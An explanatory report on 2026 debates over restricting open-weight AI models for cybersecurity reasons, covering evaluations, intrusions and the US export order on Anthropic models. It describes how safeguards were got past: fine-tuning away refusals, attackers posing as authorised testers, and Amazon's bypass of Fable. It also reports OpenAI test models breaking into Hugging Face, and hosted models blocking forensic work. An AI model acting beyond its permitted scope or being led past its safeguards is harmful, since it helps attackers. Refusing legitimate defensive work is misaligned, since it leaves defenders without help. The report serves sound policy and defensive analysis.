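# Proposals to restrict open-weight frontier AI models over cybersecurity risk, and controls at the inference, data-centre and chip level

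## Open-weight models, cyber capability and the points of control

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. These models now raise a security question because the most capable AI systems can find flaws in software and break into computer networks, and the best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. During 2026, officials and companies in the United States and China proposed limits on publishing such models. Other proposals would allow publication but put controls on the companies that run models for customers, on the data centres that rent out machines, or in the chips.

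### Weights, and why "open source" is usually the wrong term

A language model turns a request into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers used in this arithmetic. Developers set the weights by training the model on vast amounts of text, adjusting them until its output improves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who has them can run the model to get answers (inference) or train it further on new material to change its behaviour (fine-tuning).

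The developer of a closed model keeps the file and offers access only through a service, such as a chat application or an API (the connection through which other software sends requests). Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with weights, training data and code and no restrictions on use. For misuse, the decisive step is making the weights downloadable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats this step as a change in kind, because the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down.

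Many people call all downloadable models "open source". In software, that term implies that users can see the source code and are free to use, study, modify and share it. Most developers of open-weight models publish neither their training code nor their data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta did with its Llama models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the code for preparing the data and training the model, and all the training data they can legally share. According to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition found that research models such as Pythia and OLMo met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*,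 the security technologist Bruce Schneier considers the definition too lax because developers can withhold some of the data.

That dispute is about transparency, meaning whether outsiders can audit and rebuild a model. It matters little for cybersecurity, because anyone with the weights can run or alter a model without its training data.

### Safeguards in the file and safeguards around it

Some protections against misuse are built into the weights. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and they can filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Other protections are part of the service around the model: classifiers (smaller models that label requests or answers as allowed or suspect), account monitoring, checks on who the customer is, and the power to ban a user or withdraw the model. None of the service's protections come with published weights.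 A developer can release a classifier with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch it off.

Refusal training stays in a model's weights when they are downloaded, but it is often easy to reverse for someone with access to them, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious.

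Filtering the training data is harder to undo, since nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. But much of the encouraging evidence concerns biology. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where dangerous and useful knowledge are closely intertwined.

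Developers who release a model's weights also lose the ability to withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove copies that people have already made. Some developers have also avoided central hosts. The French company Mistral AI released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system without a central point of control.

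Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once a model's weights are released, its developer can neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace an incident to its source. This admission is somewhat more credible because staff of Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

Closed models are still not secure. Attackers get past their safeguards at a high rate, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and thieves could steal the weights. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, rejects the idea that open models are inherently more dangerous and sees a greater risk in government favouring one design over the other. Its case rests on flexibility, lower cost and competition, which are real advantages. Hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines,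 for example, and security teams can study an intrusion without sending the evidence to another company. But these advantages do not solve the problem of recall, because the developer of an open model, unlike the developer of a closed one, mostly cannot respond to a mistake discovered after release.

### What offensive cyber work consists of

An attack on a computer system usually begins with a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. Attackers find vulnerabilities by reading code closely or by feeding a program strange inputs until it malfunctions. To use the vulnerability, the attacker must then write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of the mistake. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the example of inputs that corrupt a program's memory so precisely that it runs whatever code the attacker chooses.

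A single exploit rarely completes an attack either. It may open one machine, where the intruder looks for passwords and further weaknesses, then moves to the next machine and repeats the process until the valuable data or the controls are within reach. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that what worried them most about Claude Mythos Preview was its ability to build the separate pieces and also join them into a complete attack. Their employer, Anthropic, withheld the closed model from general release in April 2026.

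Evaluators test these abilities separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, uses short tasks to test single skills and simulated networks to test whole attacks. One simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-defended organisation.

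Like attackers, defenders search for vulnerabilities and often write exploits to find out which ones matter, but they then repair the software. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to ship 271 additional fixes in one release, more than 20 times its monthly average. Anthropic did not train the model for this work. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which helped with both patching and exploiting.

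This is a serious difficulty for any rule that permits good programming models and forbids good hacking models. It also makes single requests harder to screen, since a request to find flaws in code does not show whether the person asking is responsible for that code. It remains unsettled whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Zhang leans towards the view that attackers do, because they need only one successful exploit while defenders must guard every opening, and cites an early poll of experts that favoured offence at least in the short term.

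### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer uses an online coding assistant, which runs on an open-weight model, to check a program for security flaws. The request goes to an inference provider, a company that runs the model and sells access to it. The provider need not be the model's developer, because any company can download the weights and offer the service. The provider has the account details and can read both the request and the answer. It can refuse individual requests, block answers, ask for proof of identity or close the account. It can also restore the classifiers and monitoring that were lost when the weights were published, either by choice or because a law requires it.

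The inference provider may own its machines, but it often rents them from a compute provider, which controls the data centre. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a compute provider has the customer's identity and billing records and can measure how the hardware is working. From these it can probably recognise large-scale training or inference and estimate how much computation a customer has used. It cannot tell which model is running, or what users have asked it, without looking into the customer's code or data. It can cut off an account, and routinely does, but it cannot refuse to run a particular model because it cannot identify it. Heim and colleagues thought that further technical work might change this. Some large companies both run models for customers and rent out bare machines, and what they can see depends on which service the customer has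 bought.

The AI chip, most often a graphics processor (GPU), is at the end of the path and performs the arithmetic. The owner of the machine decides what runs on it. The manufacturer ordinarily cannot see that work after the sale, and the chip processes the arithmetic for a software repair and for an attack in the same way. For now, the main opportunity to refuse comes earlier, when a government decides whether the manufacturer may export the chip to a given buyer. Some proposals would use the hardware itself, for instance through attestation, a cryptographically signed report that identifies a chip and the software it runs. Others would encrypt the weights so that a chip could use them only with an authorised key. Tse and colleagues consider this promising, but nobody has demonstrated it for models of frontier size.

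All three points of control apply after release. Controls before release act on the developer while it still holds the only copy of the model. They include mandatory tests, a period of access for vetted users, and a decision not to publish. If such a control works, it covers every later user, but it also denies the model to legitimate users. It reaches only developers that the government can compel. A control after release can be more selective, but it affects only people whose requests pass through the party that applies it. Release can also change a model's legal status, since US export rules exclude published weights. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. Tse and colleagues conclude that the threshold for unacceptable dangerous capability should be lower for open release than for a hosted service.

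### Four users

A control that stops one kind of attacker may not affect another. Zhang criticises AI developers for leaving their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes that they specify six attributes before testing a model: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure matters most for the controls discussed here. They can be compared by how they affect four users: a customer of a hosted service; a criminal who downloads the weights and runs them on rented machines, perhaps under a false name; a group with its own server; and a state with its own data centres and specialists.

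| User | Inference provider | Compute provider | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a hosted service | Can read and refuse each request | Knows the inference provider, usually not this customer | Belongs to one of the two companies |
| Criminal renting machines | None | Can check identity and close the account | Belongs to the compute provider |
| Group with its own server | None | None | Belongs to the group |
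| State | None | None outside its control | Belongs to the state; new imports may need a licence |

Running a downloaded model without an inference provider, as the last three users do, is called self-hosting. It is harder for some of them than for others. The largest open-weight models require substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. They add, however, that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which people who could never have done that work can then download. The hosted customer can also choose among companies, so a strict inference provider may simply send that customer to a lax one.

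### The debate before 2025

The US government examined many of these questions in 2024. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 had called for a report on open weights, which the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) prepared. The agency received 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out in July and advised the government to monitor the risks but impose no restrictions for the time being. NTIA judged the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

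NTIA assessed marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what is already possible. It counted a danger only if it exceeded the danger from closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation. This approach guards against blaming open models for harms that would occur anyway. But as Bengio and colleagues have since pointed out, a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal.

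NTIA found the marginal cybersecurity risk of open models unclear, because free hacking tools had existed for years and attackers might not think it worthwhile to rebuild their methods around AI. The agency suspected that the largest near-term effect would be on phishing and other deception. It also said open models benefit defence, including through tools that organisations could run on sensitive data without sharing it.

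The benefits remain, but the assessment of the risk is out of date. In 2026 Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on code repositories with roughly 7,000 entry points, and the model gained full control over the execution of ten fully patched targets. That model was closed, but NTIA had expected open models to reproduce the abilities of closed ones "within months or years" and had recommended that the government measure the delay. AISI now does so, and in July 2026 it found that open models lagged closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months. NTIA had also warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had released the models.

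## What evaluations and intrusions in 2026 show about open-weight models

AISI and its US counterpart both measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and the gap depends on the task. There is less evidence from real intrusions, and it is harder to interpret, because it comes mainly from attackers who left traces or used a service whose provider could monitor them.

### The gap in months

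CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It used nine benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which placed it about eight months behind the frontier. According to DeepSeek's own report, it matched models only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and they include an unpublished software test. Developers choose which scores to report, so CAISI's estimate is more credible.

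To turn scores into months, CAISI adapts a method that examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI fits these values to all the successes and failures, then reports ability on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro had 800 points and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, had 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

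The eight-month finding is mainly about general ability, and cybersecurity was a small part of it. CAISI tested cybersecurity with a single benchmark of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a program to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46% and V4 Pro solved 32%. V4 Pro's score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran it on only some of the challenges and inferred the rest from the statistical model.

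AISI measures the gap more simply, by finding the closed model whose results an open model most nearly matches and counting the months between their releases. Some of its evidence comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from 18 that a technically trained person with little security experience could usually solve to eight that require ten or more years in the field. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network described earlier, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

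CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates separately how far behind closed models the model was in general ability and in cyber ability, so the two can be compared directly. Each estimate in the table is the time by which the open model trailed closed ones. The first two columns of estimates are CAISI's and the last two are AISI's.

| Open-weight model | General ability | Cyber benchmarks combined | Short cyber tasks | Simulated network attack |
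|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | About 8 months | No separate estimate | 5 months | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | Just under 7 months |

Measured in months, the gap in cyber capability is no wider than the gap in general capability, and for GLM-5.2 it is narrower. The cyber gap is wider for long attacks. AISI cannot tell whether the models stall because they lack the hacking skill for a particular step or because they lose track of a plan with dozens of steps.

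A lag in months also doesn't measure how far the frontier moved in that time. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. On graduate-level science questions the two were almost level, at 91% and 93%. Much of the difference between these gaps arises because science tests have become too easy to separate the models, so it is not clear evidence that GLM-5.2 is especially weak at hacking. On CAISI's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%, a gap about as wide as the one in exploit writing.

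The tests may overstate how far open models lag behind closed ones, for two reasons. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of open models, and thinks it slightly underestimates them as a result. CAISI tested closed models with the surrounding service's safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers use them with the safeguards on. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can use its full capabilities, so the gap is smaller than the published one for an attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards.

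AISI found that, at the developers' list prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help when a model sometimes succeeds, but not when it can never complete a step.

### From parts of an attack to a whole one

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, first as a service, and promised to publish the weights before the end of the month. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it was better than GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models.

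The clearest shortfall was in finishing an exploit. ExploitBench contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to making it run code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The leading closed models reached it on an average of 20.

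On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest US models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The best publicly available closed models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten.

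A success rate of one in ten offers defenders little reassurance, because a criminal with many possible victims does not need to succeed against any particular one. But the network had no defenders, and its designers had planted a route through it. In a real organisation, the nine failed attempts could set off alarms. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it a way in.

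Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached a similar result with different tests in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The tests covered short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended searches for vulnerabilities in real products. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the multi-stage scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, could do at the end of 2025. GLM-5.2 had often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage but got no further. Neither model produced a verified result against real products. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to poor reliability over long tasks, including recovery from setbacks, than to missing security knowledge.

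Removing knowledge from the training data may not limit the danger, because general improvements like those that produced Mythos Preview's hacking skill could be enough to close the gap.

Some developers do train models directly for security work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. The company published scores on two benchmarks, ExploitBench and CyberGym. DeepSeek's generous account of V4 Pro is a reason to treat developers' own scores with caution. Model size is easier to verify, and GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters (individual weights), according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* lists 750 billion for GLM-5.2, its predecessor,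 and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A smaller model needs less memory, so more people can run it on their own machines.

### The mark that closed models set in December

Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a much harder network with no planted route to success. Both OpenAI models in the title took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

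Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software monitors each machine for attacks. The models started on a machine with a network connection but no login details for the company's systems. AISI told them only that their goal was to gain administrative control of the research domain. They then formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

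The test conditions still favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards. No security team, human or automated, responded to the intrusion, and an important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Most real companies rely on cloud services and on old, neglected systems, neither of which Zero Energy has, so an ordinary business could be harder or easier to attack. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

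Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The evidence since then is mixed. Kimi K3 completed the older network attack within about three months of the first closed model, but could not finish one browser exploit. Frontier models have also improved on the multi-stage scenarios, where Kimi K3 had only just recorded its first solve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on these scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. Defenders should probably plan for 2027, but that date is much less certain than the lag in the earlier tests suggests.

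### What the models refuse

GLM-5.2's refusals did little to slow evaluators. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI wrote, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI then gave it to carry out step by step with software tools. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in cybersecurity and biology. SaferAI also found that the model refused none of its offensive cyber tasks or its biology tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

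The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a user states an intention to do harm. Such a safeguard would stop careless users but barely hinder professional attackers, who have no reason to state their intent. Refusal training may be unable to do better for tasks that defenders also need to perform. Kimi K3's safeguards likewise did not prevent it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

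All these tests left the models' trained refusals in place, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The Financial Times showed in its own test that users can quickly remove the safeguards on open models.

### Open-weight models in real intrusions

By October 2026 some attackers had rebuilt their methods around AI, though NTIA had doubted in 2024 that they would find this worthwhile. The US security company CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an operation by a China-linked group that the company tracks as Vapor Panda. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, beginning on 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 US organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy.

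The group ran most of the campaign on a DeepSeek model and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. It connected both to ARTEX, a freely available framework. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes ARTEX as a harness, software that gives a language model a command line, a shared record of its findings and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. A human operator remained in charge and typed instructions in Mandarin. Google's threat researchers, who have studied other ARTEX attacks, have not yet seen evidence of hacking without human involvement.

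The campaign's success is less clear than its reach. CrowdStrike's report confirms that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, a figure repeated in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger number includes cases where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded, so it is less certain than the count of nine, though it may be closer to the true total.

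The model mainly increased how much the attackers could do. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the agents pursued "multiple attack paths in parallel" and changed approach when one failed, which let a single operator apply more techniques to more targets. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Even if most of those commands were simple, a group that already had targets, malware and trained operators could do the work of many more people.

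It could also do so cheaply. The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes) during one intrusion. If the model was V4 Pro, this input would have cost about $2,400 at the full rate CAISI recorded in the spring. The actual cost could have been a small fraction of that, because much of the text in such a job repeats and repeated text has a much lower rate.

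The case is weaker evidence about open weights than it first appears. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its documentation. DeepSeek sells access to its models as well as publishing them. If Vapor Panda ran its own copy, nobody could have intervened. But if the group bought access from an inference provider, that company could have, and the case shows a problem with lax services rather than open weights.

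Attackers have also got this kind of help from closed models. CrowdStrike examined four other groups that carried out attacks between May and August, including one that compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting health care in Argentina. The groups relied largely on versions of Claude, Anthropic's closed model, along with DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which cites an article in WIRED. All four got past the safeguards, often by presenting the attack as authorised security testing.

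The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, observed in 2026 that most documented criminal use of AI had so far involved closed models. Its *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) nevertheless urges the British authorities to prepare for open ones now. Closed models dominate the record partly because Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor their customers and publish reports on the abuse they find, whereas outsiders normally cannot see requests to a self-hosted model. CrowdStrike could study the four groups only because they had left their servers open to the internet. The documented cases therefore show that closed models are useful to criminals without establishing how rarely criminals use open ones.

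### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The Decoder reported that fending off the attack took real effort. Hosted models blocked Hugging Face's forensic work on the intrusion, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. OpenAI later said that its forthcoming Astra model was not involved.

The blocking is unsurprising because an investigator has to show the model the intruder's commands and exploit code, and a classifier that looks for such material will find it in the investigator's request just as it would in the attacker's. Hugging Face's experience is the best evidence that restrictions on hosted models can hurt defenders when they most need help. A developer can reduce the problem by approving security teams for fuller access, but a victim that has not applied beforehand may be unable to wait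 for approval during an attack.

A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented the incident, because the attack came from a closed developer's own tests. The incident does show the value of keeping capable open models available, since one of them helped Hugging Face. But that model was already public and behind the frontier, so the case does not show that investigators also needed the next, stronger model.

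### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have some structural advantages when everyone has the same model. They know their own systems, can examine them at leisure and can look for flaws before a product ships. A proper fix removes a flaw for every attacker at once. Open weights let defenders do this work on private code and logs. The security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for work close to the frontier, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry and another firm, Semgrep, found it on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, the tasks defenders do most.

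Restrictions can also hinder defenders more than attackers. An honest security team accepts a refusal or fills in an application, while the groups that CrowdStrike studied lied about their purpose. If a rule removed open models without improving the safeguards on closed ones, determined attackers could still get help from closed models that refuse many defenders.

The contrary argument starts from the difference between finding a flaw and removing it. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities entered the public record between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%, so the number exploited has roughly doubled too.

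Repairs have not kept up with reports of flaws. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of those reports were probably recent, and the ledger may lag behind the repairs. Even so, about 4% is a low rate for a programme run by one of the best-equipped companies in the field. Many maintainers are small teams or volunteers, who don't gain more time for repairs when a model finds more flaws.

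A published patch does not end the danger either, because anyone can study it to find the flaw before customers have installed it. ExploitBench reproduces this situation by giving the model both the flaw and its patch. In July the leading closed models produced a complete exploit about half the time, and the open models never did. An open model that could do this would give every organisation less time to install updates. The NCSC now advises patching within hours instead of days, which large technology companies can attempt but hospitals with old equipment often cannot.

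Both arguments can be right about different organisations. A browser maker that controls its code and updates its users automatically may gain more from a strong open model than its attackers do. A small manufacturer with unpatched servers gains little, because its difficulty is fixing flaws rather than finding them. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which organisations with access to the best closed systems can prepare. Delaying the release of weights to lengthen that window will not help much if defenders do not use the time to make repairs.

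### What marginal risk requires one to measure

Estimating marginal risk requires comparing what the same attackers can do with and without the new release, allowing them their best alternative in each case. A high score on ExploitBench is not enough on its own to establish that risk.

The existing tests supply part of this comparison. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17 and produced the first complete attack. This is a fair measure of what the second release added for someone who lets the model work alone, but most known attackers do not work that way. Vapor Panda had a skilled operator who chose targets and gave instructions, and AISI did not measure how much the Zero Energy models could help such a person. A controlled trial in which human teams attack the same network with different models would better measure what a new release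 adds for such attackers.

A proper estimate would also separate the skill a model provides from the freedom to use it undisturbed. An open model adds little skill for an attacker who can already use a stronger closed one. But a company serving a closed model can easily notice a campaign that sends more than a thousand commands an hour, so the attacker risks losing access halfway through and perhaps leaving evidence of who is responsible. Self-hosting an open model removes that risk, even if the model is not the best available.

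The benefits of a new release also depend on what defenders could already use. Hugging Face's investigation counts in favour of releasing a new model only to the extent that existing models could not have done the same work.

The results of these comparisons depend on who is using the model. A state with its own specialists and closed models may gain almost nothing from another set of published weights. A criminal group that can run a harness but could not build a model may gain a great deal, especially if closed developers keep banning its accounts. No single estimate of marginal risk would be right for both, and a restriction justified by the risk from criminal groups should be judged by whether it affects them.

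## The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and export law on published weights

The United States first applied export controls to an AI model in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used a licensing requirement to take Anthropic's two newest closed models off the market for more than two weeks. This worked because the weights had never left the company's control. The same law barely restricts weights that a developer has already published, and an American developer who needed a licence before publishing weights could argue that the requirement violates freedom of speech.

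### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was meant for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

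Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June conflict. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He wrote that it had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Amodei disputed the finding in calls with officials and argued that the bypass was narrow.

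At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

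The export order was in effect a product recall, and Lutnick apparently intended this. When Amodei said on the phone that the company could no longer keep the model available, Lutnick answered "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable stayed restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look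 for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so.

### The government's reasons and the experts' objection

In his letter, Lutnick gave the reason as the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems (*Scoop*, 2026).

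The case for the order is that Fable and Mythos share a model, so if Fable's safeguards failed, its users might gain the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. Even a harmless demonstration of such a failure could therefore be a serious warning. On this reading, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a sweeping suspension is the conservative choice because officials can stop the transfer first and settle the technical merits later.

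Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, which more than 80 security executives and experts signed within two days. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* accepts that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and writing exploits, but argues that they are not uniquely good at it and that other models, including Chinese ones, could reproduce Amazon's results. The signatories argued that the order therefore took the best tools away from defenders without denying attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. Not all of them opposed regulation, and they asked that any rules be based on scientific evaluations, go through public rule-making and give developers time to fix a problem.

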